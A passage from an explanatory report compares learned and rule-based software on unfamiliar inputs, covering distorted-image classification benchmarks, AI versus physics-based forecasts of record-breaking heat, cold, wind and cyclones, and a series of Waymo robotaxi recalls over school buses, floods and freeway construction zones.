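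Success on the old tests may also mean that they no longer contain anything unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C throughout LAION. They therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with stickers cut from them. The task was to sort the pictures into 16 categories, and 19 students did it too, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture:

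| | Accuracy on the new distortions |
|---|---|
| Best model (a version of EVA) | 67.5% |
| Best person | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet | 19.9% |

The best models beat people at recognising objects under distortions the models had probably not been trained on, though people still did slightly better on mosaics. The models' biggest advantages were on pictures with disturbed brightness or objects covered by stickers. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identified it from the visible background.

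One large model correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures but only 57% of the distorted ones. After further training on pictures with the same six distortions, it reached 88%. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information to classify more of them correctly, but the model could not use it until it had seen examples. This fits Karpathy's view that developers should fix an edge case by adding data, though they must first know about the distortion.

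Ordinary image edits can also still cause errors. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including compression and brightness changes. It found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits reduced accuracy in tasks that relied on the models' output.

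The strongest general-purpose models also lose accuracy when a task changes. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of a standard set of visual puzzles, such as jigsaws and paper folding, and 80.6% of a second set designed to differ from it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of these models had trained on the standard puzzles for this test, so the second set may simply be harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet test was.

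### The predictions about unseen cases

Advocates of learning expected it to beat written rules on tasks like this one, including on unfamiliar inputs, and it has, by a wide margin. AlexNet was nearly twice as accurate as the hand-designed features on the rebuilt test. The scores since CLIP also support their prediction about larger models with more varied training, though the choice of training pictures mattered more than their number.

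Marcus expected errors to increase with distance from the training examples. They do, both for sketches without close counterparts in the training data and for distortions that are absent from the web. But the increase is much smaller than it was for the networks of 2019, and people also make more errors on the distorted pictures. Marcus also predicted that a written rule would stay accurate. These comparisons can't test that because they include no fully hand-written system, and the one partly hand-written system also lost accuracy.

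Koopman worried that a network would remain confident as its errors increased. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that image classifiers' confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy as the pictures became more damaged. In October 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* presented a method for telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones under such changes.

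Much of the progress came from widening the range of training examples. Pictures that used to lie outside that range, as the icy road did in the speed example, now lie inside it or close to its edge. It is hard to measure how far outside the range a photograph lies, because pictures have no natural scale of distance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to use another CLIP model to judge which pictures were alike. Temperature has such a scale, so a forecaster can tell exactly how far a heatwave exceeds the highest temperature in the training data.

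## Weather forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Hand-written and learned programs now forecast the same weather from nearly the same starting data, and a few days later anyone can check which forecast was more accurate. No other task allows such a close comparison of the two on unprecedented inputs.

### Two ways to compute a forecast

The usual standard of comparison is HRES, a physics-based program from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide in 137 layers (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, 2026). HRES starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current weather that combines measurements with an earlier forecast. It then uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state of every cell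 a few minutes later, and repeats this step until the forecast covers ten days.

A much simplified step for heat carried by the wind looks like this:

new temperature = T + (wind speed × time step / cell width) × (T upwind − T)

A wind of 10 metres per second moves air 3 km in five minutes, a third of the way across a 9 km cell. If the cell is at 30 °C and the air upwind is at 33 °C, the cell therefore warms by a third of the difference, to 31 °C. The same rule warms a cell from 48 °C to 49 °C when the air upwind is at 51 °C, even if nobody has ever measured 49 °C there.

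HRES also uses simplified formulas to approximate clouds and turbulence, because these are often smaller than a grid cell. Developers tune the constants in these formulas to match observations, and the formulas could become inaccurate in unusual weather.

GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Aurora from Microsoft are neural networks with no equations of motion. They were trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a worldwide grid, usually with data from 1979 onwards. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and combines them.

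Learned models run thousands of times faster than physics models, but they still depend on hand-written software. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's physics program, which fills the gaps between measurements. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis made the same way.

### Errors that grow with the margin

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) began the current dispute. It defines a *record* as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. For 2020, the study found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. About one in 1,100 of the values checked was a heat record, so even large errors on heat records would hardly change a model's average score.

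Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). They and Pangu-Weather also forecast wind more accurately. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind alone, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

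The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A model that could never forecast beyond the old record would produce this pattern. If the record is 40 °C and the model forecasts 40 °C, it is 1 degree too low when the temperature reaches 41 °C and 3 degrees too low at 43 °C. The models did forecast some records, so any such limit is not absolute. HRES had almost the same error on cold records whatever the margin, and underestimated heat and wind records only mildly as the margin grew.

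Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns and extrapolate badly. In a statement from the University of Geneva, Zhang describes the models as limited to past extremes "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The learned models also tended to fail on the same records, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, so running several of them would give less protection than running one alongside HRES. Separately written programs also often fail on the same difficult inputs.

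However, a global training set may already include conditions that would break a local record. A record temperature for March may be ordinary in July or in another country. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines whether learned models can apply patterns from similar events in other places.

### Training without strong cyclones

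Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the learned model FourCastNet from scratch on different versions of the archive for 1979–2015. One version left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The cut took out a quarter of the data, so another version left out a quarter at random but kept the strong cyclones. The researchers trained five networks on each version, using different random starting numbers.

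The team then tested the networks on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Randomly removing a quarter of the training data made little difference. The networks trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their tropical training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

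In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all of 255 slightly different forecasts from networks trained on the full data reached category 5 pressures. Every forecast from networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, which is the kind of silent failure that Koopman warns about. All the networks had similar accuracy on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so the usual tests would not have revealed the fault.

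Networks did much better when strong cyclones from only one ocean were left out of their training data. FourCastNet trained without those from the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and on 3 of 13 it did about as well as when trained on the full data. It evidently applied what it had learned from Atlantic hurricanes and other tropical storms. Winter storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures can be just as low, probably because different processes drive them.

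This is strong evidence that FourCastNet could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. However, it is an early model, and Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of weather. They expect the result to hold for newer models that learn in a similar way, but did not retrain any.

### Why the average misses records

Another possible explanation for Zhang and colleagues' evidence is the networks' training objective. Developers usually train them to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the best forecast by this measure is the average of the possible outcomes.

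Suppose a town's July record is 40 °C, and that today's conditions give an 80% chance of 38 °C and a 20% chance of 43 °C. The average is 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 43 = 39 °C. One forecaster always issues this average in such conditions, and another always issues 43 °C:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, record days | False alarms per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C | 4 | 16 | 0 |
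| 43 °C | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Both forecasters have the same information. The first is much more accurate overall but never forecasts a record. The second scores perfectly on record days, because that score ignores its 80 false alarms. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. If testers score only the extreme events that occurred, forecasters do best by predicting extremes too often.

HRES computes one possible course of the weather, which can include a 43 °C day. A learned model may look worse at forecasting records because it outputs an average of the possible courses, even if it represents the weather equally well.

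The same effect can make errors grow with the margin. Suppose the best possible forecast is 38 °C, and actual temperatures follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. On days above 40 °C, the average temperature is 41.1 °C, so the forecast is 3.1 degrees too low on average. The average underestimate rises to 4.7 degrees on days above 42 °C and 6.6 degrees on days above 44 °C, only because the tester selects more extreme days. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to show that growing underestimates do not prove that a ceiling exists.

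The argument doesn't rule out a ceiling either. Averaging should matter least in forecasts for the next day or two, when the possible outcomes are still close together. But Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in those forecasts, so something else probably contributed to it.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and included two other checks. They compared errors only where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and they compared false alarms when both models missed records at the same rate. HRES did better on both checks.

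### Misses against false alarms

Zhang later joined some of the critics in a direct study of the problem. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the weather of 2022. They used the same starting data for all four models and checked them against the same analysis. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

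| Model | Heat records missed | Heat alarms that were false | Wind records missed | Wind alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast about 1,521, of which 531 were correct. Aurora forecast 380, of which 268 were correct. HRES therefore caught 263 more records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record. That many false alarms might be acceptable to a hospital that needs to open a cooling room, but not to a company that has to stop a factory.

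HRES correctly forecast far more wind records than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did, and a larger share of the records it forecast actually occurred. Its advantage over those two models therefore doesn't come only from forecasting records more often.

The ranking depended on how the study scored the forecasts. When Biegert and colleagues calculated squared error only for records that occurred, HRES was generally best, as in the earlier study. They then used a score that also counts false alarms:

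(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

Here x is the forecast, y the outcome and t the record, and the small plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as 0. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C scores 1 when the temperature reaches 41 °C, and a forecast of 41 °C scores 3 when it reaches only 39 °C. A false alarm is penalized three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. On this score, Aurora was generally best and HRES was much worse than all the learned models at longer lead times.

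Both choices bias the comparison. The first ignores false alarms. The second, like the squared error it comes from, is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, so it favours models trained to predict that average.

A third approach measures how much information a forecast contains. If temperatures often exceed 40 °C when a model forecasts 38 °C, an experienced forecaster can treat a 38 °C forecast from that model as a warning. Biegert and colleagues corrected each model's forecasts in this way before scoring them. HRES then scored best at short lead times but was no longer consistently ahead. All the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained slightly less.

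In Biegert and colleagues' June study of 2020 forecasts, GraphCast's forecasts contained more information than those of HRES for every kind of record and at every lead time. But the researchers fitted the correction to the same forecasts they scored, so this result shows what a forecaster might achieve in the best case. A correction fitted to earlier years largely preserved the ranking of HRES and Pangu-Weather on moderately extreme weather, but its results moved further from the best case as the thresholds became more extreme.

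### Forecasts that give probabilities

The dilemma is easier to avoid if a model predicts a probability instead of a single temperature. Weather services already do this with an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting data or calculations. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of breaking it is 20%.

A common score for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the town with a 20% chance of a record, a forecaster who says 20% has an average score of

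0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

Always saying 0% scores 0.20, and always saying 100% scores 0.80. Lower is better, so the forecaster does best by stating the true chance. A score with this property is called *proper*. This works only if the score includes days without a record, because on record days alone, always saying 100% would give a perfect score.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of the heat of 2022 from ECMWF's physics ensemble and two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. At three days' lead time, the Brier score for heat records was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics ensemble, and 21% better for GenCast. Both learned ensembles scored better than the physics ensemble in every region of the world.

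Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022. All the physics forecasts from 36 and 12 hours earlier were too low, but the learned ensembles, especially GenCast, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

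Wessel and colleagues corrected some of the physics ensemble's errors with a simple statistical formula fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble completely missed about as few records as the learned ensembles did, but its Brier score for records was still worse than theirs.

The learned ensembles' probabilities were also reliable. Records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected physics ensemble predicted. This result does not fit Koopman's warning about overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

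However, Wessel and colleagues defined records using the years up to 2017, and WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of the 2022 records may have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021 and moved the threshold further and further beyond them. They measured the distance in units of local variability, which is how much the highest value for that month usually varies from year to year. If the record is 40 °C and the unit is 1.5 °C, two units beyond the record is 43 °C.

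They tested WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast and two other learned ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. Their main score adds up the Brier scores for every threshold from the chosen one upwards, so it covers the size of an extreme as well as its occurrence. The table shows how much better or worse the learned ensembles did than the physics ensemble at two days' lead time:

| Threshold | Heat | Cold | Wind |
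|---|---|---|---|
| At the old record | 18% to 34% better | 34% to 41% better | Three 16% to 19% better, small GenCast 29% worse |
| Two units beyond it | 55% to 62% better | 20% to 42% better | Three still better, small GenCast 37% worse |

The learned ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble grew the further the heat was beyond past experience, whereas a ceiling should have made it shrink. But only 28 values in the test were two units beyond a heat record, and some of these probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from the other values. The physics ensemble gave such extreme heat about eight times as much total probability as its frequency justified, so the learned ensembles did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 values, three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble.

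The results for cold are more convincing. All four learned ensembles did better than the physics ensemble on the 203 values that were two units beyond a cold record, and WeatherNext 2's average error score was about half the physics ensemble's.

For wind, the deep learning models' advantage over the physics ensemble shrank at longer lead times. In ten-day forecasts of winds two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

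### Which dataset counts as the truth

Most grid cells contain no weather station, so testers usually take their estimate of what happened in each cell from ERA5 or from the analysis that HRES starts from. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268, about half of the ERA5 total, were in both.

The choice of reference dataset can reverse the ranking of forecast models. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a coarser grid, with forecasts two days ahead. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the same forecasts of the same records were judged against the HRES analysis. Forecasts tend to be closest to the dataset that the model was trained on or started from.

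Zhang and colleagues judged the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, as most studies do. They also compared all the models against the HRES analysis, and HRES performed best in that comparison too. Van Velthoven and colleagues' results suggest that this choice of dataset favoured HRES on temperature. For wind, they found that HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset they used.

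The learned ensembles' scores also depend on which dataset they are judged against. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast had been trained further on HRES analyses. When Wessel and colleagues judged them against ERA5 instead, the two models' Brier scores for heat records at midnight Greenwich time were worse than the physics ensemble's.

Weather station readings are a more independent check, although both datasets also use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. The learned ensembles still missed 50% to 52% of station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Misses were much more frequent than against the HRES analysis, probably in part because a grid cell cannot show every local peak.

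*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) also uses station measurements where possible. It includes less extreme days so that a model can't do well just by always forecasting extremes. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, only one of three learned models, ECMWF's AIFS, beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time. None beat HRES on the lowest temperature, which matters because hot nights prevent people from cooling down. But all three did better than HRES on the less extreme days.

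### Cyclone winds

Learned models forecast a cyclone's path very well but often underestimate its wind. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, WeatherNext 2 gave more probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics ensemble did. However, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics ensemble's peak winds were within 10% of the HRES analysis on average.

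The training data explain at least part of this. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a network that imitates ERA5 perfectly will underestimate them too. An image classifier that learns wrong labels from its training set has the same problem. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast were also trained on the more detailed HRES analyses, but their wind speeds remained closer to those in ERA5. They learned the usual relation between wind and pressure nearly as it appears in the analyses, so their storms were too weak but otherwise plausible.

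Better training data can apparently correct much of the weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of cyclones as well as on analyses. It forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics model with a far finer grid. WeatherNext Cyclones has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. This is Karpathy's remedy of adding examples to the dataset, and it works for the kinds of storms in the database. These results do not show how the model would handle a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

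A cyclone can also be unusual in its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### What is settled and what is not

The studies agree that learned models that give a single forecast predict records less often than they occur, and that HRES misses fewer of them. Anyone relying only on Aurora or GraphCast for warnings would need to know this. KIT (2026), from the Karlsruhe institute where Zhang now works, quotes co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable." His claim is too strong for heat, because learned ensembles have now beaten the physics ensemble on records, including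 at weather stations. It has more support for wind, because HRES did better on observed wind records whichever dataset was used, and some learned ensembles lost their advantage at values far beyond the record.

Marcus predicted that a network's errors would grow outside its training range while a written rule stayed accurate. Sun and colleagues' experiment supports the first part for cyclones. The second part is only roughly true, because HRES missed almost half of the heat records in 2022 and raised many false alarms. The heat results are weaker evidence against his prediction than they first appear, because a local record can lie well within a network's training range if the training data include hotter weather elsewhere.

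No one yet knows whether current ensembles could forecast heat more extreme than any in their worldwide training data. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out a limit at that point, and their main results cover a single year. The most direct test would be to repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment on a current ensemble, removing the worst heatwaves everywhere from its training data and then testing whether it can forecast them.

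## Waymo's robotaxis: floods, school buses and freeway construction zones

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses learned and hand-written software together to drive its robotaxis. Nobody can therefore compare the two inside the car the way a forecaster can compare a neural network with a physics program by running both on the same day's weather. But Waymo has had to explain several repeated failures to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and its explanations give some idea of what went wrong.

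### One car, two kinds of software

Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* describes learned models that combine camera, radar and laser data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. A separate layer of software checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo's staff also decide which roads the cars may use and in what weather. The recall filings describe what the software's features do but not whether they were hand-written or learned.

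Even engineers with full access to the code might disagree about which part to blame. Suppose a network estimates a 60% chance that a stopped bus is about to move, and a hand-written rule makes the car clear the way whenever that chance is above 50%. The car then drives past a bus that is loading children. One engineer could blame the network for its estimate, and another could blame the rule for not checking the bus's stop sign first, since changing either would have prevented the mistake.

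Tesla has largely removed this division. Its early 2024 release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips and "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Karpathy had argued for this kind of replacement in 2017. Such a network has no separate rule about buses to correct, so engineers usually have to change the training to fix a mistake.

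Tesla's regulatory record doesn't show which design is safer. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. NHTSA opened another investigation, into Tesla's Cybercab, one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Most Teslas also have a person at the wheel who is supposed to step in, so their crash rates reflect both the driver and the software.

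### Six recalls and their vehicle counts

A robotaxi recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them itself, so no customer has to bring one in. The figures below for school buses, floods and construction zones come from Waymo's filings. The figures for chains and gates come from CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. The figures for November 2026 come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

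| Problem | Recall | Vehicles | Known cases | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting chains, gates and similar objects | May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 reports | Software, by 26 December 2024 |
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Driving into floods | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on roads and weather |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software, 16–29 June 2026 |
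| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | None yet, freeway service suspended |
| Disobeying police who direct traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software, by 6 November 2026 |

The vehicle counts include every car that carried the software, whether or not it ever malfunctioned. They also give only a rough idea of the fleet's growth, because the flood recall covers two generations of Waymo's system, while the June recall covers only fifth-generation cars that can drive on freeways. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, it estimated the number of vehicles at about 2,000 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Its later query about the same defect covers 2,895 vehicles, while Waymo recalled 3,067. Press reports tend to round both figures to about 3,000.

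### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and it had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus was sometimes classified as blocking the bus and, in the report's words, "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle."

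The car had therefore detected that it should stop. The feature and the new prediction method may each have worked as intended, but combining them caused the failure. Similarly, FFmpeg's reserved slice number had been harmless until programmers restructured the code around it.

Waymo's software fix stopped its cars from putting clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Every car had the fix by 17 November 2025. When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

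Cameras on the Austin school district's buses kept recording violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district counted 19, including five after Waymo wrote to reassure it on 5 November. By late January the count was 23 (Education Week, 2026). Austin recorded 14 violations in roughly the first eleven weeks of the school year and nine in the next eleven, which included the Christmas holidays. Some cars didn't have the repair until mid-November, but a complete repair would have left fewer violations.

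The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one of the later cases, from 12 January 2026, which had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

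Koopman had warned that remote help works only if the car requests it in time. This car did request help, but the answer it received was wrong. The November repair could not prevent the failure because it applies only when the car classifies the bus's signals as on. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the case does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at this task.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, after finding that most of the incidents it knew of came after the repair was completed on 17 November 2025. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before then, and about nine months of school followed, so this finding alone doesn't show that the repair did little. Even if the repair had prevented 70% of incidents, those nine months would have produced as many incidents as 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 months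 at the old rate, which is more than the two months before the repair.

An exact comparison would need the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's document marks the total as confidential. Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If that is right, its later changes may have worked better than the first.

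### Flooded roads

Flooded streets are an edge case for self-driving cars, and Waymo's cars encountered several in the spring of 2026. On 20 April, an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

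The car detected the danger and slowed down but then made the wrong decision, so this failure differs from the overconfident misreading that Koopman describes. The defect affects only faster roads, where stopping suddenly is also dangerous, so the software may have been balancing one risk against the other. Waymo does not explain this, and the form's field for the cause is empty.

As an immediate repair, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules so that cars would avoid fast roads that might flood, but it did not change how the cars handle water. NHTSA replied that the report lacked a final remedy and that Waymo would have to amend it. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such restrictions are a useful fallback because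 they don't depend on how the car responds to water, but somebody has to know in advance where the water will be.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began driverless freeway rides for the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that the Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann listed construction, police activity, animals and crashed vehicles among the things that differ on freeways, and said the company had studied all these cases and "made sure" its cars could handle them. Construction and police activity both later led to recalls, so Waymo had foreseen these kinds of edge case, if not the particular scenes.

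NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars then drove into closed construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into zones that the road authority had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into the construction area. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car had sped up among the signs and lights while police were in the distance.

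Waymo gives two causes in the filing and joins them with "and/or". The software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or it was "failing to recognize the construction zone", or both. The recall accounts differ in what they attribute to perception and what to priorities:

| Failure | Did the car recognise the situation? | What it did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, it stopped or slowed | Put clearing the way above waiting |
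| Flood, April 2026 | Yes, it detected the water | Slowed but drove on |
| Closed ramps, April 2026 | No | Drove past the signs |
| Closed lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | May have put other hazards first |

Poor recognition, the usual explanation for a network's failure on an unfamiliar scene, clearly fits only the closed ramps here. In the school bus and flood cases, the car had the information it needed. Marcus has suggested that a general rule, such as never running into big things, would help with scenes that a network has not trained on, but these cases show that general rules can conflict. "Stay still for a school bus" and "do not block a bus" are both sensible, and the failure was in choosing between them. Somebody has to write the priority order for every such pair, or train a network to learn it.

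Waymo took its cars off the freeways on 19 May and began updating them on 16 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June and expanded to Austin in September.

The same kind of failure then happened again. Rivers reports eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to get past police making a "traffic break", according to the Associated Press (2026). Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan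 had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California, but guessed correctly that he should stay behind the patrol car.

Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the sequence from the recall notice. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway service in other states the following week and filed two recalls on 19 November.

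The other recall concerns police who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed that repair on 6 November but had no final repair for the closed lanes at the end of the month.

### Why the June repair did not hold

Waymo attributes the closed-lane cases in November to unusual circumstances, stresses that nobody was hurt, and calls the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. The DMV describes the November cases as "recurring incursions" and points out that they happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar cases in May.

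Both descriptions can be true, because a repair can make a failure rarer without making it impossible. The rule that repaired the flight plan program is exact, because a program can tell with certainty where a code stands in a list. No code marks a closed lane, so the car has to infer the closure from cones, signs, lights and parked trucks, which look different at every site. Suppose a repair cuts the chance of entering a closed lane from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Over 5,000 closures, about five cars would still drive in, down from about 50.

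The cars probably also encountered more closures after June, since Waymo added a city and more cars. The change of 6 November was meant to keep cars away from closures, but it could work only where Waymo knew about them. A road crew that puts out cones after a burst pipe or a crash may not tell anyone.

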